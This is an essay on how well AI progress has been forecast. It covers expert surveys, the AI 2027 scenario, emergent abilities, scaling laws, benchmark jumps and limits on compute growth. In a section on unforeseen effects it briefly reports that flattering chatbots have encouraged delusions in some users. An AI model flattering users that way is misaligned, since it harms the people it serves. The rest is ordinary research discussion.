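The same experts gave 2030 as the median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours, while superforecasters gave 2028. If the horizon were 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and reached eight hours four years later, it would be doubling only about once every three years. This makes the experts' forecast much bolder than it first appears, though they may have had reasons to expect such a slowdown.

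Panel members also disagree a lot, which the median doesn't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the total variation in experts' forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's forecast. Some panel members may therefore forecast AI progress well even where the median forecast is poor.

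### Forecasters who expected fast progress

The 2025 survey had a different group of 421 participants, most of whom had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025. The last column shows the share of participants' 80% ranges that contained the result.

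| Question | Starting value | Forecast | Result | Ranges that held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 25% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
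| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Across the five benchmarks, participants' 80% ranges contained the actual outcome 81% of the time on average, almost exactly as often as they should. For revenue and public opinion, the average was 65%. The benchmark finding is the best evidence that people can forecast AI benchmarks a year ahead, though it covers only five outcomes, and fewer than half the participants gave a usable range.

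News also made the task much easier for later forecasters than for those who answered in early December. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the FrontierMath record jumped from 2% to 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low, and later ones were about 10% too high.

The revenue error came from assuming the wrong growth rate. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, but many participants assumed it would double or triple. The survey's starting figure was also out of date, but even from the true revenue rate of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, tripling gives only $19 billion.

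Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected such machines later, so accuracy about next year's scores is weak evidence of whose long-term view is right. Epoch AI notes that some people expect high scores soon but doubt that the scores mean much for real work.

### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research, leading to superintelligence by the end of 2027. They included many numbers so that readers could check the scenario later. They grade it by the pace of real events, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast as predicted.

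AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. At that pace, two years of the scenario would take about three years. The individual results varied widely:

- SWE-bench Verified was meant to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, a fifth of the expected gain.
- OpenAI's revenue rate reached about $20 billion, ahead of the $18 billion in the scenario.
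- A valuation of $500 billion for the leading company came in October 2025 instead of June.
- METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as the model behind the scenario implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as a graph the group had published, which contained an error.

The overall grade depends on how the group averages these results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Weighting all 15 equally gives 75%, but the group preferred to average by category so that computing power wouldn't dominate the grade.

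In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as a central figure. At 75%, an AI that the leading company would value more than all its human programmers would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. They also removed older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the higher grade doesn't necessarily mean that progress has sped up.

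The scenario's largest numerical error was its forecast of how much the public would care about AI. In the scenario, China's government also merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says this has not happened, as far as the group can tell.

Each detail added to a scenario makes the whole less likely to come true, so a scenario is not quite a forecast. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says AI 2027's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer was 2030. If events continue at 75% of the scenario's pace, Kokotajlo's early forecast was somewhat too fast, and Lifland's could turn out too slow.

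Naam calls such forecasters "stunningly accurate" in many cases, but argues that the scenario greatly overstates the length of the tasks AI can complete in real work at OpenAI and Google. AI progress can be nearly on the scenario's schedule when measured on METR's tasks and still be far behind it in that work.

### Dates for general AI

*2025 in AI predictions* checks several predictions that broad milestones would arrive in 2025. Elon Musk thought that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year, a prediction the review marks as mostly false. Victor Taelin, a programmer, was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of the year, but it did not.

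Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 2025. None did. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. In November 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the seven, in a form that a computer can check. If the proof stands, McLau's forecast was about a year too early. The experts were right to think a solution by 2040 more likely than not, though few of them can have thought it likely in 2026.

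Forecast dates for general AI have sometimes moved later even as benchmark results improved. The Metaculus median moved decades earlier after 2020, but in February 2026 it was 2033, two years later than it had been a year before, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Over the same year, METR's longest time horizon grew about twelvefold. One reason for the difference may be that the Metaculus definition requires abilities in robotics, where progress has been slower. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it arrives this century.

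### Whether the errors follow a pattern

Experts and superforecasters have usually underestimated benchmark scores. The Forecasting Research Institute also found underestimates in earlier forecasts for MATH, MMLU and the reading comprehension test QuALITY. But the 2025 survey and *AI 2027* both overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, and the survey was almost exactly right on FrontierMath.

The record on social effects is mixed. Forecasters expected public concern and OpenAI's higher valuation too soon, but the survey underestimated revenue and the risk that AI would help people make weapons. The errors on valuation and revenue ran in opposite directions within the same industry and year, which doesn't fit well with a general claim that technologists expect social change too early.

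Underestimates can also be detected earlier than overestimates, because a record score can only rise. If a forecast for December is too low, the record may pass it in May, but we can't know that a forecast is too high until December. Both of the panel's recent misses, on LiveCodeBench Pro and the 80% horizon, were underestimates detected before the deadline. Any list of errors compiled before the deadlines will therefore overrepresent underestimates.

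For AGI, the bias is in the opposite direction. Until AGI arrives, we can score only the forecasts whose dates have passed, not those for 2033 or 2050, and every forecast we can score was too early. The failed predictions for 2025 are evidence against the people who made them, but they don't show that forecasters in general expect AGI too soon.

People also remember large misses better than small ones. The MATH forecast became a standard warning about underestimating AI, and at least one superforecaster in the later tournament cited it as a reason to expect faster progress. The video forecast from the same contest was off by only 2.3 points. Many of the misses also share a cause. Minerva's results proved the forecasts of Hypermind, Samotsvety and the tournament's superforecasters wrong, so those three errors are far from independent.

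## Steady trends and sudden abilities

Minerva's jump on the MATH benchmark proved several forecasts wrong. A general measure of AI progress can stay on trend through such a jump, because an average can change steadily even when its components change erratically.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gave the first full account of this pattern in AI. The paper came from Anthropic, and Amodei was one of its authors. Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts, and is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that actually came next. Average loss falls very regularly as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so they can estimate a larger model's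 loss before they train it.

Particular abilities improved much less regularly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit sums right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion version got 8% right, and the 175-billion version 80%. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. Those Gopher results come from models that differ nearly fiftyfold in size, so the rise between them may have been less abrupt than it looks.

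Ganguli and colleagues compare a model's average loss and its specific abilities to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than individual days. If one token in a million were the answer to a sum, a model could go from blind guessing to perfect addition while its average loss barely changed.

### Abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They plotted scores on eight tasks against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, for models from five families. On each task, scores stayed near random guessing over a wide range of compute and then rose well above it. GPT-3's arithmetic improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations, but Google's LaMDA did not show a similar improvement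 until about 10^23, so one family's threshold predicted the other's poorly.

One of the eight tasks, Word in Context, tests whether a model understands how a word is used. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than chance, even when trained with about 5 × 10^23 operations. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance without a redesign, trained with five times as much compute. Someone extrapolating from the earlier scores would have wrongly concluded that larger models of this kind would never learn the task.

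Some techniques also began to work only in large models. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps, an early form of what reasoning models do, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with more than about 10^23 operations. Wei and colleagues caution that better data or training methods can lower such thresholds. For example, one team found that training models to follow written instructions helped only at around 68 billion parameters, but another soon got the same behaviour from smaller models of a different design.

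### All-or-nothing scoring

Many of these tasks give credit only for a completely correct answer. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that this scoring can make gradual improvement look like a jump. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability *p*^10.

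| Success on each step | Average steps correct out of ten | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

If a task has ten independent steps and success on each step rises from 70% to 95%, success on the whole task rises from about 3% to 60%. A small test makes this rise look even more sudden. With 100 questions, a model that completes 0.1% of tasks will score exactly zero about nine times in ten, so it seems to lack the ability altogether.

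Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted how much of each answer was wrong, instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the original scoring but added many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified there appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. When they replaced right-or-wrong marking of LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which takes account of the probability a model gives to each answer, the jumps disappeared. They also deliberately created jumps in small image-recognition networks, which improved smoothly when marked on single images but seemed to gain an ability suddenly when they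 had to classify several images in a row without a mistake.

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation a year earlier. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still flat. They called the explanation incomplete, partly because scores also jumped on tasks with no intermediate steps, where a model only has to choose an answer. The later work on LaMDA partly answers this objection, since multiple-choice marking is also all-or-nothing.

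Even where the scoring explanation is right, the jump can matter to users. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Wei replies that for abilities like arithmetic, only the right answer matters. A total with two of its three digits correct is of little use to an accountant. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, adds that Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to predict which measures will improve abruptly, or when.

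Encryption also has all-or-nothing outcomes, since an attacker either reads a message or doesn't. Cryptographers could still forecast when DES would become breakable because they knew the number of keys and the falling cost of trying one. To forecast an AI ability the same way, we would need to know how many steps the task has, how fast success on each step is improving and whether mistakes are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues assume independence, which they acknowledge is false, though the assumption fits the arithmetic results fairly well.

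### Jumps that smoother scoring does not remove

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* leaves open the possibility that models gain some abilities suddenly, and later researchers found cases that its explanation doesn't cover. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on MMLU and a similar Chinese test. Performance began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain level. This was true for accuracy, the probability given to the right answer and the Brier score, even though the last two give partial credit.

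*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. The models' scores fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure based on the worst-predicted token in each answer. Chance therefore partly determines whether a model learns an ability. If larger models are more likely to land in the successful cluster, a developer who trains one model of each size will see a jump at a size that depends on luck. The odds of success could still rise smoothly with size, but measuring them would require training many models of each size, which would be extremely expensive for the largest.

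*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. Researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal representations during a single training run. According to the review, it is still an open question which sudden changes in behaviour reflect real changes inside the model.

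### Predicting test scores from loss

If loss is predictable and determines what a model can do, we should be able to predict a model's test scores by first predicting its loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often loss predicts test scores. They re-examined an earlier study's results on 46 tasks and found that scores followed a simple curve as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%), which would allow results from small models to predict those of larger ones. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, alternately rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then suddenly rose.

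The earlier study reported that averaging across dozens of tasks gives much clearer trends. In the same experiments, average performance was thus fairly predictable, although performance on most individual tasks was hard to predict.

The 39% figure doesn't measure how often such predictions would work for today's leading models. Only the tasks that stay flat and then rise sharply are examples of emergence, and some of the others may just lack data. Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with results from a second study and found that three showed different trends. One of them, a reading test called BoolQ, showed a trend in the first study but seemed to have none in the second, because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Performance on another, Commonsense QA, rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second, which offered more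 answer choices. Lourie and colleagues suggest that better methods may overcome some of these difficulties.

Multiple-choice scoring makes a model's performance harder to predict from its training compute. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem across five model families and twelve benchmarks. On the science test used as the main example, the probability a model gave to the right answer, out of everything it could write, closely tracked training compute for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when the researchers compared the right answer only with the other answers on offer, and it fell further when they marked answers simply right or wrong.

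Test scores are hard to predict because a forecaster has to predict how the probabilities of both the right and wrong answers will change. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and the most likely wrong answer 5%, so it chooses correctly. If a larger model gives them 20% and 25%, it gets the question wrong, even though it gives the right answer twice the probability that the small model did.

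The Brier score didn't solve this problem, although it had made LaMDA's jumps disappear. A smooth measure can therefore still be hard to predict.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plotted models' average accuracy on five tests against their loss, and models of different sizes, trained in different ways, all fell on one curve. For harder tests of mathematics, facts and programming, where smaller models score close to zero, the paper used the loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy. Averaging across tests and using the loss on the correct answer both help make results predictable, but neither shows when models will start solving a particular hard problem.

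*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews a 2025 result that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stays the same, even if the model's size and design change. Developers often don't meet this condition, because they change their data from one model to the next. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a recent finding that a simple formula can predict accuracy directly from training compute once a model does better than chance. The formula can predict how an ability will grow after it appears, but not when it will appear.

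After training models on text, developers train them further on more specific tasks such as reasoning, which makes prediction even harder. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared five groups of models before and after such training. Models with similar initial losses sometimes ended up with different scores, and in three of the groups, some models with a lower initial loss did worse than others with a higher one. Similarly, *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that the loss of models trained on chemical data fell steadily as size, data and computing power increased, but their results varied widely from task to task.

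### ARC-AGI-3

Two benchmarks that models nearly mastered in 2026 show how far a single score can depart from the general trend. The first, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model in an unfamiliar game without instructions, so it has to explore the game, infer its rules and goal, and plan what to do (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

People can solve all the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best-scoring leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, got 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person tested on 96% of levels.

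Many reports gave Astra's score as 99.9%. That result is real, but it came from a different harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter, which produced the 99.9% score, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The full test cost about $19,000 with the Provider Adapter, compared with $26,000 with the Standard harness.

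The harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW also corrects a popular comparison, which it had published itself, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was tested with the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

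The adapter's score may be closer to what users get if their own software keeps the model's reasoning. But to measure progress since March, we need results from the same harness, because earlier models would probably also have done better with more memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before Astra's release, reported that keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation had tripled the company's scores. Some of the very low early results therefore reflected the test conditions.

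### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of extremely hard mathematics problems. According to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, the best score when it came out in July 2025 was about 5%. Fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated.

The two scores come from slightly different sets of problems. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43. Corrections can raise scores even if the models don't improve, but they explain little of this rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had errors, about 29 were sound. A score of 5% means two or three correct answers, so the best model of July 2025 solved at most about 10% of the sound problems.

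### Whether the general trend foretold either result

Epoch AI's capabilities index rose by about 14 points a year over this period. We can use Epoch's formula for converting capability into a benchmark score to calculate the scores a steady rise would have produced. These scores depend on the benchmark's slope, so the table starts from each early score and shows results for two slopes, WeirdML's 0.08 and the original ARC-AGI's 0.21.

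| Benchmark | Early score | Implied later score, slope 0.08 | Implied later score, slope 0.21 | Actual later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness (March to September 2026) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 62.7% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (July 2025 to September 2026) | 5% | 16% | 62% | 97.6% |

Even with the steeper slope, the index would have implied 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 only in about March 2028 and 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 only in about October 2027, 18 and 13 months after the actual results. Matching those results would require slopes of about 0.83 and 0.41. Nobody could have estimated these slopes when the benchmarks came out, because a slope becomes clear only once several models score well away from both 0% and 100%. The formula is also least reliable near zero, where ARC-AGI-3 scores started.

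The index implied that scores on both benchmarks would rise, but not how soon. Its top score stayed close to trend. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, whom OpenAI quotes on its launch page, called Astra's performance "a meaningful step change".

These two benchmarks stand out because their scores rose so fast, so they are not a fair sample. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was slower than many forecasters expected. A proper test would record predictions for every new benchmark on the day it is released and score them all later.

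### Whether developers know what is coming

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praises their essay and accepts that AI's effects on employment have looked normal so far, but he disagrees with them about its dangers. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Thompson thinks every general-purpose technology brings new risks, but AI is especially abnormal because its risks are emergent and unknown even to its developers. He thinks this can justify restricting what companies may sell.

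"Unknown even to its developers" could mean that developers can't tell which abilities their next model will have. The work on emergence supports this for particular tasks, but much less for average performance across many tasks. The phrase could also mean that developers don't know everything their current model can do. Ganguli and colleagues give the early example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on GPT-3. Players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any subject, which gave them access to the model's full range of abilities. More recently, OpenAI writes that it was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3, because the model had already solved long-standing problems in mathematics. The company had to change the settings to find out what the model could do.

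Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that AI brings surprises. AI as Normal Technology, the website where they continue the argument, says that powerful technologies from cars to social media have had unpredictable effects on society because those effects come from complex interactions between technology and people. It adds that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, as did the delusions that flattering chatbots can encourage in some users. On this view, AI's unforeseen effects make it similar to earlier technologies.

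Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that an ability can look sudden in AI even though it has a long history elsewhere. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders came to rely on them. AI models improve on those tools, so the change is smaller than a comparison with unaided people suggests. But gradual improvement in tools can still leave defenders unprepared. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were rough, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

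In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan disagree mainly about how much warning people will get. Cotra, whose 2020 forecast underestimated improvements in training methods, asks why progress should be continuous enough to give plenty of warning. Narayanan expects it to be continuous by default, and says researchers can help make it so by measuring the right things. If there is no early warning, he thinks the most likely reason will be too little of this measurement. He also objects that without continuity, the case for costly precautions resembles an argument for preparing in case aliens land tomorrow.

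Cotra worries that companies will develop very general systems mainly through internal use and simulations, so that progress their staff see as gradual could look sudden to everyone else. Narayanan agrees that evidence of companies handing broad responsibilities to AI would substantially change his views, and he supports making such information available.

In the ten-step example, testing each step separately could provide a warning. While success on each step rises from 50% to 70%, success on the whole task stays at or below 3%, so a test of the whole task would miss the progress. This works for a danger that someone has already identified and can break into steps, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. Thompson's concern also covers abilities that nobody has thought to test.

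## What drives the trend and whether it can last

Extending a curve assumes that whatever produced it will continue. The 1990s forecasts of attackers' computing power held up because chipmakers kept making faster and cheaper chips. AI models have improved because developers used more computing power and more data, found more efficient training methods, and hired more people to look for them. All of this costs money, and any of it could slow down.

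### What the scaling laws measured

Amodei bases his forecast of exponential growth on scaling laws, and links to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which he co-wrote at OpenAI. The researchers trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They then measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. If a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln(*p*). When the researchers chose the best model size for each computing budget, the average loss followed a power law:

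*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.050

Here *C* is training compute and *C*₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%.

| Training compute | Loss, as a share of its starting value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 10 times | 89% |
| 100 times | 79% |
| 1,000 times | 71% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% |

A model with a loss of 3 typically gives the right token a probability of about 5%. Ten times the compute would raise that to about 7%. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the number of parameters (exponent 0.076) and the amount of data (exponent 0.095). They found that the law for compute held over eight orders of magnitude with no sign of weakening, but wrote that the loss has to level off before it reaches zero.

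Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added that limit to the formula. They trained over 400 models with *N* parameters on *D* tokens and fitted

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*

The first term, *E*, is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The other two terms are the added loss from a limited model and limited data. More compute can shrink them but cannot bring the loss below *E*.

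The two teams disagreed about how to use more compute. Given ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and trained it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues would have increased both about 3.2 times. Hoffmann's team tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, compared with 60% for Gopher. Hoffmann's team attributed part of the disagreement to the training settings Kaplan's team used, which made models trained on less data perform worse than they could have.

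Several of the largest models of 2020 to 2022 had roughly followed the earlier advice. Developers could predict loss well enough to plan around it, but the best way to lower it was less settled than the smooth curves made it seem. Researchers have proposed corrections to the newer formula too. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the data and challenged the confidence intervals Hoffmann and colleagues had reported.

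### Whether the laws predict exponential capability

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that scaling laws "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". Kaplan and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which is narrower than general cognitive capability. They found that prediction improves as a power law, so equal additions of compute bring smaller and smaller gains.

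Amodei's conclusion can still be right if developers keep multiplying their compute and capability rises fast enough as they do. Benchmarks provide evidence for the second condition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates from Epoch AI's data in which the capabilities index rises by 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.72). Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods.

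Ten times the effective compute therefore adds about 15 index points. By Epoch AI's rule, five points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so the horizon becomes eight times as long. The horizon thus grows almost in proportion to effective compute, and it grows exponentially over time only while effective compute does. This supports Amodei's claim for one measure of capability, though the evidence is Epoch AI's and METR's data, not the 2020 scaling laws. Cunningham and colleagues add that outsiders know little about how much compute developers have used since 2024.

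### How fast the inputs have grown

Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of the main inputs. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Staff at the leading developers doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, and revenue roughly tripled.

Estimates of training efficiency vary much more. A threefold efficiency gain means developers need a third as much compute to reach the same result. The table converts each estimate into index points, using the 6.5-point relationship.

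| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Index points per year from efficiency alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 3 |
| Pretraining, models of the largest size | 2.5-fold | 6 |
| Pretraining | 3-fold | 7 |
| Whole training process | 3.5-fold | 8 |
| Whole training process (2026 estimate) | 10-fold | 15 |

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Estimates that also cover later stages, such as training in reasoning, can include gains that pretraining figures leave out. Estimates also depend on scale, because some methods save more compute in large models than in small ones. Secrecy can distort estimates too, because if a developer used three times as much compute as outsiders think, its methods will look three times as efficient as they are.

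We can check whether these inputs add up to the trend. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it adds about 10 index points, and a threefold efficiency gain adds 7, for a total of 17. That is fairly close to the 14 to 15.5 points a year that the top score has risen since 2024. But the same calculation gives 17 points a year for the period before April 2024, when the index rose by only 8.3, so the recent agreement may be partly luck. With the tenfold estimate, the total would be about 25 points a year, much more than public models have gained.

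The sum also suggests that if training compute stopped growing, efficiency gains alone would add about 7 points a year, and the time horizon would double about every eight months instead of every four. Progress may be even slower than this, because researchers need compute to test new methods. Cunningham and colleagues note that efficiency gains have historically depended on growing compute.

### What could slow the inputs

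Training compute has grown faster than the stock of chips. This can continue for a while because developers use only a small share of their chips for any one final training run. In 2024, OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development compute for final runs and the rest for experiments and other training. If its research compute grew as fast as the world's chip stock while its final runs grew 4.5-fold a year, those runs would use all of that compute in a little over seven years, and experiments would run short of compute well before then.

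A burst of spending can also look like a lasting change. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd thought Claude Mythos Preview might mark an acceleration. He warned that it was one data point, and that an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic could not sustain, might explain it.

Further growth depends on investors, because leading developers pay for most of their spending with outside investment, not revenue. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, which UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) calls the largest such sale in history. A company that spent that amount in one year and tripled its spending every year would need $2.2 trillion in the fourth year. Falling chip prices would let developers buy more compute with less money, but wages don't fall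 in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues also list electricity and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits.

How much training data developers need depends on which scaling law they follow. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, the number of training tokens should rise with the square root of compute, so if compute grows 4.5-fold a year, tokens have to roughly double each year. Starting from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022, developers would need 28 trillion in 2026 and about 570 trillion in 2030. Under Kaplan and colleagues' rule, they would need only about 36 trillion in 2030. Some economists expect a shortage of good data to limit models. Others reply that most efficiency gains come from getting more out of the same data, in which case a shortage would matter less.

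Running finished models also takes chips. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Growth at that rate has to end soon, because a share can't exceed 100%. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from about $50 in April to about $600 in late August. If it kept growing at that rate, it would pass $200,000 a day a year later. Willison guesses that the steepest part of the rise, in late July, began when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

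### When AI improves AI

AI might overcome some of these limits by doing AI research. Encryption had no comparable feedback loop, because a stronger cipher doesn't help anyone design the next one.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would cause a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. Let *A* be the efficiency of training methods, and suppose that it improves at a rate proportional to *A*^*φ*. The exponent *φ* determines the shape of growth:

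- If *φ* is below 1, improvements become harder to find faster than earlier ones help. With *φ* = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 41% longer than the last.
- If *φ* is exactly 1, growth is exponential.
- If *φ* is above 1, growth is faster than exponential. With *φ* = 1.07, each doubling takes about 5% less time than the last.

In industries from farming to computer chips, the exponent has been well below 1, so companies have needed ever more researchers to keep growth steady. AI adds a feedback loop in which more efficient methods produce more capable models, and those models can help people find still better methods. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of its links, so one weak link can keep it below 1.

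To estimate the loop's strength, Cunningham and colleagues assume that training efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which would mean that 1% more research effort eventually produces 1% more efficiency. That 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the capabilities index. The loop therefore sustains itself if each added index point raises research productivity by at least about 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9%, so they conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be growing.

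Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9%, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.6%, which leads to a smaller one, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. At 15%, the total grows without limit.

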